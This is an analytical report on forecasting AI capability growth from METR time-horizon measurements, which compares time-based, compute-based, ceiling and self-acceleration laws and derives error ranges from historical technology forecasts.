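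The January change alone affected the trend. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The table shows the doubling times before and after the change.

| Models included | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

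(METR did not rerun the models from before 2023, so the top right figure uses their original estimates.)

New tasks can't explain the whole speed-up, because it also appears in the column for the original tasks, where the doubling time falls from 196 days over the whole period to 109 days (3.6 months) for models from 2024 onward. The two columns are not independent evidence, though, because the two sets have 155 tasks in common (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026).

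Comparing single models across task sets is even riskier. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 5.3 hours on the 228 tasks. An increase to 27 hours a year later means doubling about every five months, noticeably slower than METR's 3.6 months. But the 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks, so the change of tasks could explain much of the difference.

A separate benchmark gives a broadly similar growth rate. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a forum post that applies METR's idea to a set of machine learning problems, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months between mid-2023 and early 2026, with a 95% range of 3.8 to 5.8 months. It estimates a time horizon of 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about three times METR's estimate for the same model. The choice of tasks therefore heavily affects the estimated length of a time horizon, but has less effect on how fast it grows.

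### Time or compute

METR's exponential is a time law, like Moore's law. METR compared it with a linear trend, which adds the same number of minutes every year, and with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a particular date. For models released up to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either. Unlike a hindcast, this comparison didn't test whether a trend fitted to earlier models would have predicted later ones.

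Whitfill and colleagues argue that the growth depends on compute instead. In their model, the time horizon $H$ depends only on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $Q$. Write $g$ for a yearly growth rate, and let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

$$g_H = \gamma\,(g_C + g_Q)$$

Efficiency comes from experiments, through the equation in the previous section, $dQ/dt \propto Q^{1-\phi}E^{\lambda}$. Dividing both sides by $Q$ shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/Q^{\phi}$. That rate can stay constant only if $Q^{\phi}$ grows as fast as $E^{\lambda}$, so in the long run

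$$g_Q = \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\,g_E$$

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that efficiency approaches this rate within months while compute is growing so fast. They also assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute. Training compute, experimental compute and the total then all grow at the same rate, $g$, which gives

$$g_H = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\right) g$$

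This would not be much use for forecasting if $\gamma$ changed as models improved. But time horizons and research compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which is possible only if $\gamma$ was constant too. If it stays constant, the growth rate of time horizons will be proportional to that of research compute, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons will too.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes built with the same methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, and a single slope shared by all families and benchmarks explained 91% of the variation. The line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't consider the result decisive.

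One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, under which growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI then reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than on the simple trend.

The delay is longer at 80% because the 80% time horizon is shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. If the slowdown lengthens the doubling time from 7 months to 21, each remaining doubling takes 14 months longer. If the 80% time horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, it needs 2.3 more doublings than the 50% one to reach the same length, which adds 2.7 years to the delay.

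We can't tell from the 2019 to 2025 data whether time or compute is the better predictor. If time horizons and compute grow at constant rates $g_H$ and $g$, then by Sahal's identity a graph of one against the other on log scales is a straight line with slope $g_H/g$, whatever the cause. For OpenAI the two rates were nearly equal. Whitfill and colleagues also use this steady growth to show that $\gamma$ is constant, so the period that supports their compute law is one in which a time trend was bound to fit just as well.

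### A ceiling

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make the case for a ceiling in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to METR's estimates for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's turning point, where growth in minutes per year starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted an S-curve, but its turning point was far in the future.

The two groups can reach opposite answers because they measure errors differently. Ge and colleagues minimise squared errors in minutes, so only the last few models matter much. Forecasting four seconds for GPT-2 instead of the actual two has almost no effect on their fit. METR minimises errors in logarithms, so the same miss counts as much as forecasting four hours instead of two. By Ge and colleagues' measure, the S-curve's typical miss is about 5 minutes and the exponential's is 18. They acknowledge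 that this comparison is unfair to METR's curve and only tests fit to past data.

They also offer a second model, with an explanation behind it. It splits capability into a base model and "reasoning", which means training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers:

$$H = c_1\, b(t)\,\bigl[1 + c_2\, r(t)\bigr]$$

where $b$ and $r$ are S-curves for base capability and reasoning, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Because the two parts multiply, rapid growth in reasoning can hide the levelling off of the base. The estimated turning points are 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

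The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point. Leading models had time horizons of around 100 minutes at this curve's turning point in mid-2025, so its ceiling was roughly 200 minutes. METR had already estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although the 95% interval started at 110. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Part of that rise could come from METR's new tasks, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. But raising the ceiling by 55% would bring it to only about 5.2 hours, still below the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

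The two-part model did better, but its forecast also looks wrong. METR's long-run trend reaches about six hours in July 2026. An S-curve can at most double after its turning point, so if the base had nearly levelled off by then, the ceiling is around 12 hours. The best public models were at 27 hours by November, more than twice that ceiling, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the tasks differ.

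These results are evidence against the predicted dates but not against ceilings in general, since a higher ceiling would have fitted the early data equally well. Ge and colleagues say that progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave others to judge whether to expect one. This condition is sensible, but it makes the law hard to refute, because anyone can attribute continued growth to a breakthrough that the model left out. Their stated aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. The change in METR's doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months supports them on that point, although progress was faster than forecast, not slower.

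### AI speeding up its own development

Under an acceleration law, better AI does more of the research that produces the next AI, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. Let $K$ be capability, measured in years of progress at the old pace, and let $m$ be the current speed as a multiple of that pace:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = m(K)$$

If $m$ is always 1, this is METR's exponential. If $m$ jumps to 2 and stays there, progress is still exponential, with half the doubling time. If instead $m$ grows by a constant percentage with each unit of capability, so that $m = e^{aK}$, solving the equation gives $m = 1/(1-at)$, which becomes infinite after $1/a$ years.

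The best recent evidence for such an effect comes from METR's review of progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's main finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, calculates from this that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

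In the simple equation, if the speed is 1 in October 2025 and 1.7 in November 2026, progress becomes infinitely fast in mid-2028. If the November 2026 speed is 1.3 instead, the date is mid-2030, and if it is 3, the date is mid-2027. Real progress can't become infinitely fast, so the dates only show how much they depend on one uncertain measurement.

That measurement is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR also had no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

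The review nevertheless changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. As recently as August, the most aggressive of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

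Much of the change doesn't depend on a feedback loop. If the recent pace continues with no further acceleration, the superhuman researcher arrives before the end of 2027. Extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The full model, which includes the loop, gives a median of February 2027 when limited to simulated histories that match a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026.

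Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model assigned less than a 4% chance to so large a speed-up by November. The forecasters got the direction right but badly underestimated the size. Selecting the simulations that match the new figure makes the model agree with METR's review, but doesn't test it.

A feedback loop can also weaken. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. The second step could fail if researchers have plenty of ideas but not enough compute to test them. Davidson considers a doubling of speed without such a bottleneck good evidence against the strongest versions of the bottleneck argument, but still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. The model of Whitfill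 and colleagues assumes that efficiency depends only on experimental compute, which rules out this kind of runaway loop.

### What the speed-up counts against

The time law fails in its original form. At a doubling every seven months, a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026, but it grew to 27. The law holds only as an exponential with a break around 2024.

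If the compute law holds, compute growth must have sped up as well. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year, and a dollar buys 1.35 to 1.49 times as much computing as it did a year earlier, so the company's compute grows by a factor of 4 to 4.5 a year. Compute and time horizons grew at nearly equal rates in the past, so OpenAI's time horizons should grow by about the same factor, doubling every five and a half to six months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to growth by a factor of ten a year. This test is rough because the spending figure includes the cost of serving users and METR's trend covers other companies too.

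A defender of the compute law could reply that companies changed how they use their compute. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers, took a rapidly growing share of it. Whitfill and colleagues assume fixed shares for training and experiments, but a shift within training can also raise capability faster than their formula predicts. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute and that share can't keep growing as quickly. For example, a share that starts at 1% and grows tenfold each year reaches 100% in two years and can't rise further.

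The timing fits poorly with the acceleration law. On METR's original tasks, the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 was already 109 days. Most of those models appeared in the period that METR used as its baseline for normal progress in its review of Anthropic. So most of the drop from seven months to under four happened before the speed-up that METR attributes mainly to AI. Reasoning models are a more likely cause of the drop, since the first came out in September 2024.

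A feedback loop should also have kept shortening the doubling time during 2026. *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year at the start of 2026, or a doubling every 110 days, and METR's November figure is the same. A single jump to a faster rate fits this history at least as well as continuous acceleration. But the doubling times are too imprecise, and the tasks have changed too much, to rule out a moderate acceleration over the past year.

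No law is clearly the best. The ceiling law gave the wrong dates, and each of the others needs an extra assumption to fit the data. Their predictions would diverge quickly if growth in compute halved. Starting from 27 hours, a time law with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives ten doublings in three years, or about 27,600 hours, while the compute law gives five, or about 860 hours. Under the acceleration law, the outcome would depend on how well extra AI labour could make up for the experiments lost to slower compute growth.

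### Whether equal multiples are equally hard

All four laws treat a doubling of the time horizon as the same amount of progress wherever it occurs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In METR's equation, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a flexible curve, $f$, that can rise at different rates but never falls:

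$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

They fitted both versions repeatedly, each time leaving out a fifth of the task families and predicting the results for the omitted families. The flexible curve had the better average score on all 12 measures of accuracy.

The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI model than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, the curve is close to a straight line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

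This could make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Suppose successive models improve steadily at handling difficult tasks. Their time horizon would rise steadily to 2 minutes, jump to 30 minutes because the tasks in between are not much harder than the 2-minute ones, and then return to steady growth. A forecaster who saw only the time horizons might look for a breakthrough to explain the jump.

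METR's published trend largely avoids this problem, partly by accident. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, because METR's straight line cuts across the flat stretch. The exponential trend therefore still describes a steady rise in ability, even where the figures in minutes are misleading. The correction mostly affects models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it doesn't help explain the faster growth of 2025 and 2026.

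The finding matters more for forecasts because the 228 tasks stop at about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with task length at the same rate beyond that. Forecasters therefore have to extrapolate that relationship as well as the trend in AI time horizons. If there is another flat stretch between 30 and 167 hours, AI could reach a time horizon of one month much sooner than the trend implies, and if the curve gets steeper there, much later.

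Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the time horizons themselves. METR treats each task's length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of testers and estimated times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

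The doubling time is stable because most of these errors multiply every time horizon by a similar factor, which moves the line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task changes the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, every true doubling in length might appear as an increase of only 87% ($2^{0.9}$). A measured doubling time of 3.6 months would then correspond to a true doubling time of 3.2 months. ErnestScribbler says this is the one bias that can't be tested with the public data.

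The choice of curve affects time horizon estimates more at higher reliability. In a research note, METR (2026) estimated that reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve would lower recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% time horizons by up to 100%. Forecasts of when AI will do long tasks reliably, such as the one from Whitfill and colleagues, therefore start from an especially uncertain figure.

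METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. METR rates tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an average score of 3.2, with no task above 8. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires more judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the results useful. The 3.6-month trend may not apply to work like this. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

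### Epoch AI's combined scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not depend on how long tasks take humans. It uses the combined score from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which rises with the logarithm of training compute. If each additional point always multiplies task length by the same factor, a steady yearly rise in points corresponds to a steady doubling time for task length, and doubling the yearly rise halves that time.

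METR used Anthropic's version of this index for its review and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If time horizons had followed the index, their doubling time would have fallen from about 89–109 days to roughly 47–57. METR's November figure of 110 days shows no such fall. The review covers one company's models, while the time horizons cover public models from several, and the 110 days may average over a longer period. Even so, a forecaster would see a recent speedup in the index but not in time horizons.

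Other measures are inconclusive. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several of them and found it in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have focused on these fields, where a computer can check the answers and so supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no comparable acceleration on the WeirdML benchmark, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared.

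A high score on the index doesn't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI gave its staff's tasks to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard expected of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts index scores into METR time horizons and compares them with figures from OpenAI's and Google's internal data on their own use of AI. At 80% reliability, the converted time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant, it would delay each milestone without changing the growth rate. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time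 horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, the delay will grow with every doubling.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all of these scales because no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as temperature in degrees Celsius does. Whether progress is steady, accelerating or slowing can therefore depend on the scale, as it does for time horizons and Anthropic's index since October 2025. A forecast of a specific measurement, such as the time horizon on a fixed set of tasks, avoids most of this objection because anyone can later check it against the same tasks.

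## Putting historical error sizes on an AI forecast

METR's time horizon is a specific measurement, so a forecaster can give it an error range and later find out whether the range was wide enough. Farmer and Lafond found that one formula described the forecast errors of 53 older technologies. Applying it to AI requires four premises:

- AI capability behaves like the technologies in their sample.
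- Its unit, here hours of skilled human work, keeps its meaning.
- Its drift and volatility stay constant.
- The inputs behind it, such as training compute, keep growing.

All four are somewhat doubtful. How much the doubts matter depends on how wide the range is without them, so it helps to calculate a range first.

### A range for the seven-month trend

The calculation below is this report's own illustration, not a forecast by METR or by Farmer and Lafond. It starts in March 2025, when the best public model had a time horizon of about one hour and Kwa and colleagues had estimated a doubling time of about seven months.

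Doubling every seven months is a drift of 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies, had a drift of 0.84. The linear relationship between drift and volatility in the historical sample gives a volatility of 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.19, or about 0.92.

The record from GPT-2 to March 2025 contains six yearly changes. For a forecast three years ahead, $A$ is $3 + 9/6 = 4.5$. With a correlation parameter of 0.63, the typical error is

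$$0.92\sqrt{\frac{1.63^2 \times 4.5 - 1.26\,(1 + 4.5/6)}{1 + 0.63^2}} \approx 0.92 \times 2.64 \approx 2.4$$

A log error of 2.4 is a factor of 11. The trend reaches 35 hours in March 2028, so one standard deviation either way gives a range of about 3 to 400 hours. Dividing the error by the drift converts it to time, so 2.4 log units is roughly two years of progress.

The bottom of the range needs careful interpretation because METR's trend follows the best model so far and so can't fall, whereas a random walk with this drift and volatility falls in about one year out of ten. The formula gives a 7% chance that the time horizon in March 2028 will be below the one hour already reached. A forecaster should read that as a chance of no progress.

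The figure of 0.92 comes from extending a fitted line well beyond its data. Farmer and Lafond also fitted drift and volatility on logarithmic scales, and that curve gives 0.57 at the same drift. The five fastest technologies in the sample had volatilities between 0.48 and 0.99 times their drift. At a drift of 1.19, those ratios give volatilities of 0.57 to 1.17, so both estimates are plausible.

METR's own data suggest a lower figure. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024, which is an annual change of 1.10 in natural logs. The doubling times that ryan_greenblatt gives for 2024 and 2025 convert to annual changes of 1.37 and 1.87, and the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 converts to 2.31. If 2019 to 2023 is counted as five changes of 1.10, the standard deviation of all eight changes is 0.46.

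| Source of the volatility | Volatility | Error three years ahead | In years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical sample, straight line | 0.92 | factor of 11 | 2.1 |
| Historical sample, logarithmic fit | 0.57 | factor of 4.5 | 1.3 |
| METR's growth rates | 0.46 | factor of 3.4 | 1.0 |

The bottom row probably understates the forecast error. It uses growth from after March 2025, which nobody could have known at the time, and estimating volatility from only eight changes should widen the error by another 18%. Fitted growth rates also smooth out jumps. Ho and colleagues give capability scores of 1.60 to GPT-4 (March 2023), 1.67 to Claude 3 Opus (a year later) and 2.29 to o3-mini (early 2025). Under their conversion into time horizons, the horizon grows by about 30% from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then nearly tenfold from Claude 3 Opus to o3-mini. Their list covers only notable models and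 may omit a better one from early 2024, but swings of that size fit a volatility of 0.92 better than one of 0.46.

### How well the premises hold

The historical sample consists of unit costs, mostly of industrial chemicals, whereas a time horizon measures what a product can do. Farmer and Lafond can fairly reply that they used unit costs because those were the data they had. Dividing each error by the technology's volatility removed drift from the formula, which worked for technologies with drifts from 0.01 to 0.84. The evidence is good for slow technologies but thin for fast ones, because only five of the 53 improved by more than 0.12 a year.

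The unit of measurement is a bigger worry. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the maximum scores on leading benchmarks within two years, so any long AI series has to combine several sets of tasks. Very long tasks may also be collections of shorter ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Cotra suspects that many projects lasting months are similarly made up of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some AIs managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project could itself take two months.

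Units changed in the historical data too. Televisions improved greatly, but each one still counted as one television. Farmer and Lafond expect that cleaner units would have made their forecasts more accurate, so the historical errors already include some of the error that changing units cause. But televisions changed gradually, whereas the time horizon could become meaningless fairly abruptly beyond a few weeks of work.

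Constant drift looks like the weakest premise, because each recent estimate of the doubling time has been shorter than the last. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this acceleration could compound. Research labour is only one input to algorithms, and algorithms are only one input to capability, so AI would have to make researchers roughly four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. If better models keep raising that multiple, growth will keep accelerating.

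In the same calculation, though, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Apparent accelerations can also be false alarms. When Ho and colleagues tested a detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

The error range can cover a large change in drift. If the drift doubled the day after the forecast, or fell to zero, the outcome after three years would be 3.6 log units from the forecast. That is 1.5 standard deviations with a volatility of 0.92, which is inside a 95% range, but 2.4 with a volatility of 0.57, which is outside it. No version of the range covers growth that keeps accelerating.

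Ho and colleagues say their extrapolation could fail if growth in compute slows, and few technologies in the historical sample went through a slump in production. If slower compute growth halved the drift immediately, the time horizon would be 1.8 log units below the forecast after three years, which is within one standard deviation at the higher volatility. Large data centers take about two years to build, so much of the compute for the next year or two is already under construction. For later years, a forecaster should state how much growth in compute the forecast assumes.

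### From a level to a date

Dividing the error by the drift gives only a rough error in the date. It is more exact to find when the middle and each edge of the range reach the threshold. The table shows these dates for a time horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work, starting from a horizon of one hour in March 2025.

| Volatility | Upper edge reaches 167 hours | Median | Lower edge reaches 167 hours |
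|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | September 2027 | July 2029 | June 2034 |
| 0.57 | March 2028 | July 2029 | November 2031 |
| 0.46 | June 2028 | July 2029 | April 2031 |

The ranges are lopsided because errors grow with time, and slower progress gives them longer to build up before AI reaches the threshold. With a volatility of 0.92, the range starts less than two years before the median and ends almost five years after it.

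Kwa and colleagues gave a range for the 167-hour threshold that is close to the one in the bottom row. If the time horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in about September 2027. That is before their range begins and at the early edge of the widest range in the table.

A forecaster predicting a milestone such as automated programming must also decide which time horizon corresponds to it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, says it is unclear what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite one would. If the required time horizon is ten times longer than expected, the milestone arrives 1.9 years later at a seven-month doubling time and one year later at a 3.6-month doubling time.

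The forecast date also depends on the field of work. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If time horizons in two fields both doubled every seven months, and one was 100 times shorter than the other, the field with the shorter horizon would reach each level 3.9 years later.

### How AI forecasts have scored

The seven-month trend implied about 7 hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours on new tasks, which is a log error of 1.3. With a volatility of 0.92, the formula gives a standard deviation of 1.55 for a forecast 20 months ahead, so the error is 0.85 standard deviations. AI reached 27 hours about 13 months earlier than the trend implied.

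This test was easy to pass because the one-standard-deviation range ran from 1.5 to 34 hours, and o3, at 110 minutes, passed the bottom of it in April 2025. The same miss is 1.4 standard deviations with a volatility of 0.57 and 1.7 with a volatility of 0.46. Misses at least that large should happen about 17% and 9% of the time, respectively, so one outcome isn't enough to tell which volatility is right.

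On 14 January 2026, Cotra made a more precise forecast of the longest time horizon by the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up.

By 5 March, Cotra considered this much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

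So far, the January forecast looks much better than the March one. The November figure of 27 hours is 12% above the January median, and another six weeks of growth at the 3.6-month rate would bring it to about 35 hours, still inside the January range. The March guess is about three times that. The comparison is uncertain because METR is using new tasks, and Cotra was guessing about tasks like the old ones. But the March revision relied heavily on METR's very noisy estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

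Cotra's January range was also about as wide as past forecast errors imply. If the errors are normally distributed in logs, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40 imply a standard deviation of 0.58. For a forecast one year ahead, the historical formula gives a standard deviation of 0.61 with a volatility of 0.57, and 0.98 with a volatility of 0.92.

Other forecasts have missed in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon that month was just over two hours. Epoch AI's 2022 projection of training compute and the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast of the speed-up in AI research were far too low, even allowing for their stated uncertainty.

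Ho and colleagues ran a hindcast from September 2024 and found that their trend slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose that date as a hard case because it came just before the first reasoning models. Their forward trend has done well so far. It implies growth of about 7.6-fold a year, which, extrapolated from GPT-5's time horizon, gives about 31 hours by November 2026.

Their longer forecast is a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, so the top is about 12 times the bottom. In the three-year example above, even the lowest volatility gives a 95% interval whose top is 120 times its bottom. If AI progress is anywhere near as erratic as progress in older technologies, their interval is much too narrow.

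### A procedure for a new forecast

1. **Define the measurement.** Name the tasks, the success rate and the models that count. If the evaluator changes the tasks, use models scored on both sets to connect the two series.
2. **Choose the law.** Extrapolate over time if compute seems likely to keep growing at its past rate. Otherwise use a law based on compute, and include the error in the compute forecast.
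3. **Choose the data window.** Start with the longest record, since errors in the historical tests fell as the window grew to 16 yearly changes. Then check the recent rate separately. The part of the squared error that comes from misjudging the drift is four times as large with two yearly changes as with eight.
4. **Set the range.** Calculate it with both historical estimates of volatility and a correlation parameter of 0.63. Add the measurement error of the starting level, which for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 0.64 in logs. ErnestScribbler finds that uncertainty in the human completion times widens METR's intervals by a further 14%.
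5. **Convert to a date.** Find when the median and both edges of the range cross the threshold, and repeat for other plausible thresholds.

Growth from GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 to 27 hours in November 2026 gives a drift of 1.39 a year, or a doubling every six months. Extending this trend two years gives a median of about 440 hours in November 2028. Excluding measurement error, the one-standard-deviation range is 57 to 3,300 hours using the straight line for volatility, and 130 to 1,500 hours using the logarithmic fit.

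The recent doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 2,700 hours, and the compute law gives about 110 hours if growth in compute halves immediately. Only the wider range includes either figure, so a forecaster who takes both possibilities seriously should use it. Even its median is about 11 weeks of full-time work, which is long enough for Cotra's doubts about the unit to apply.
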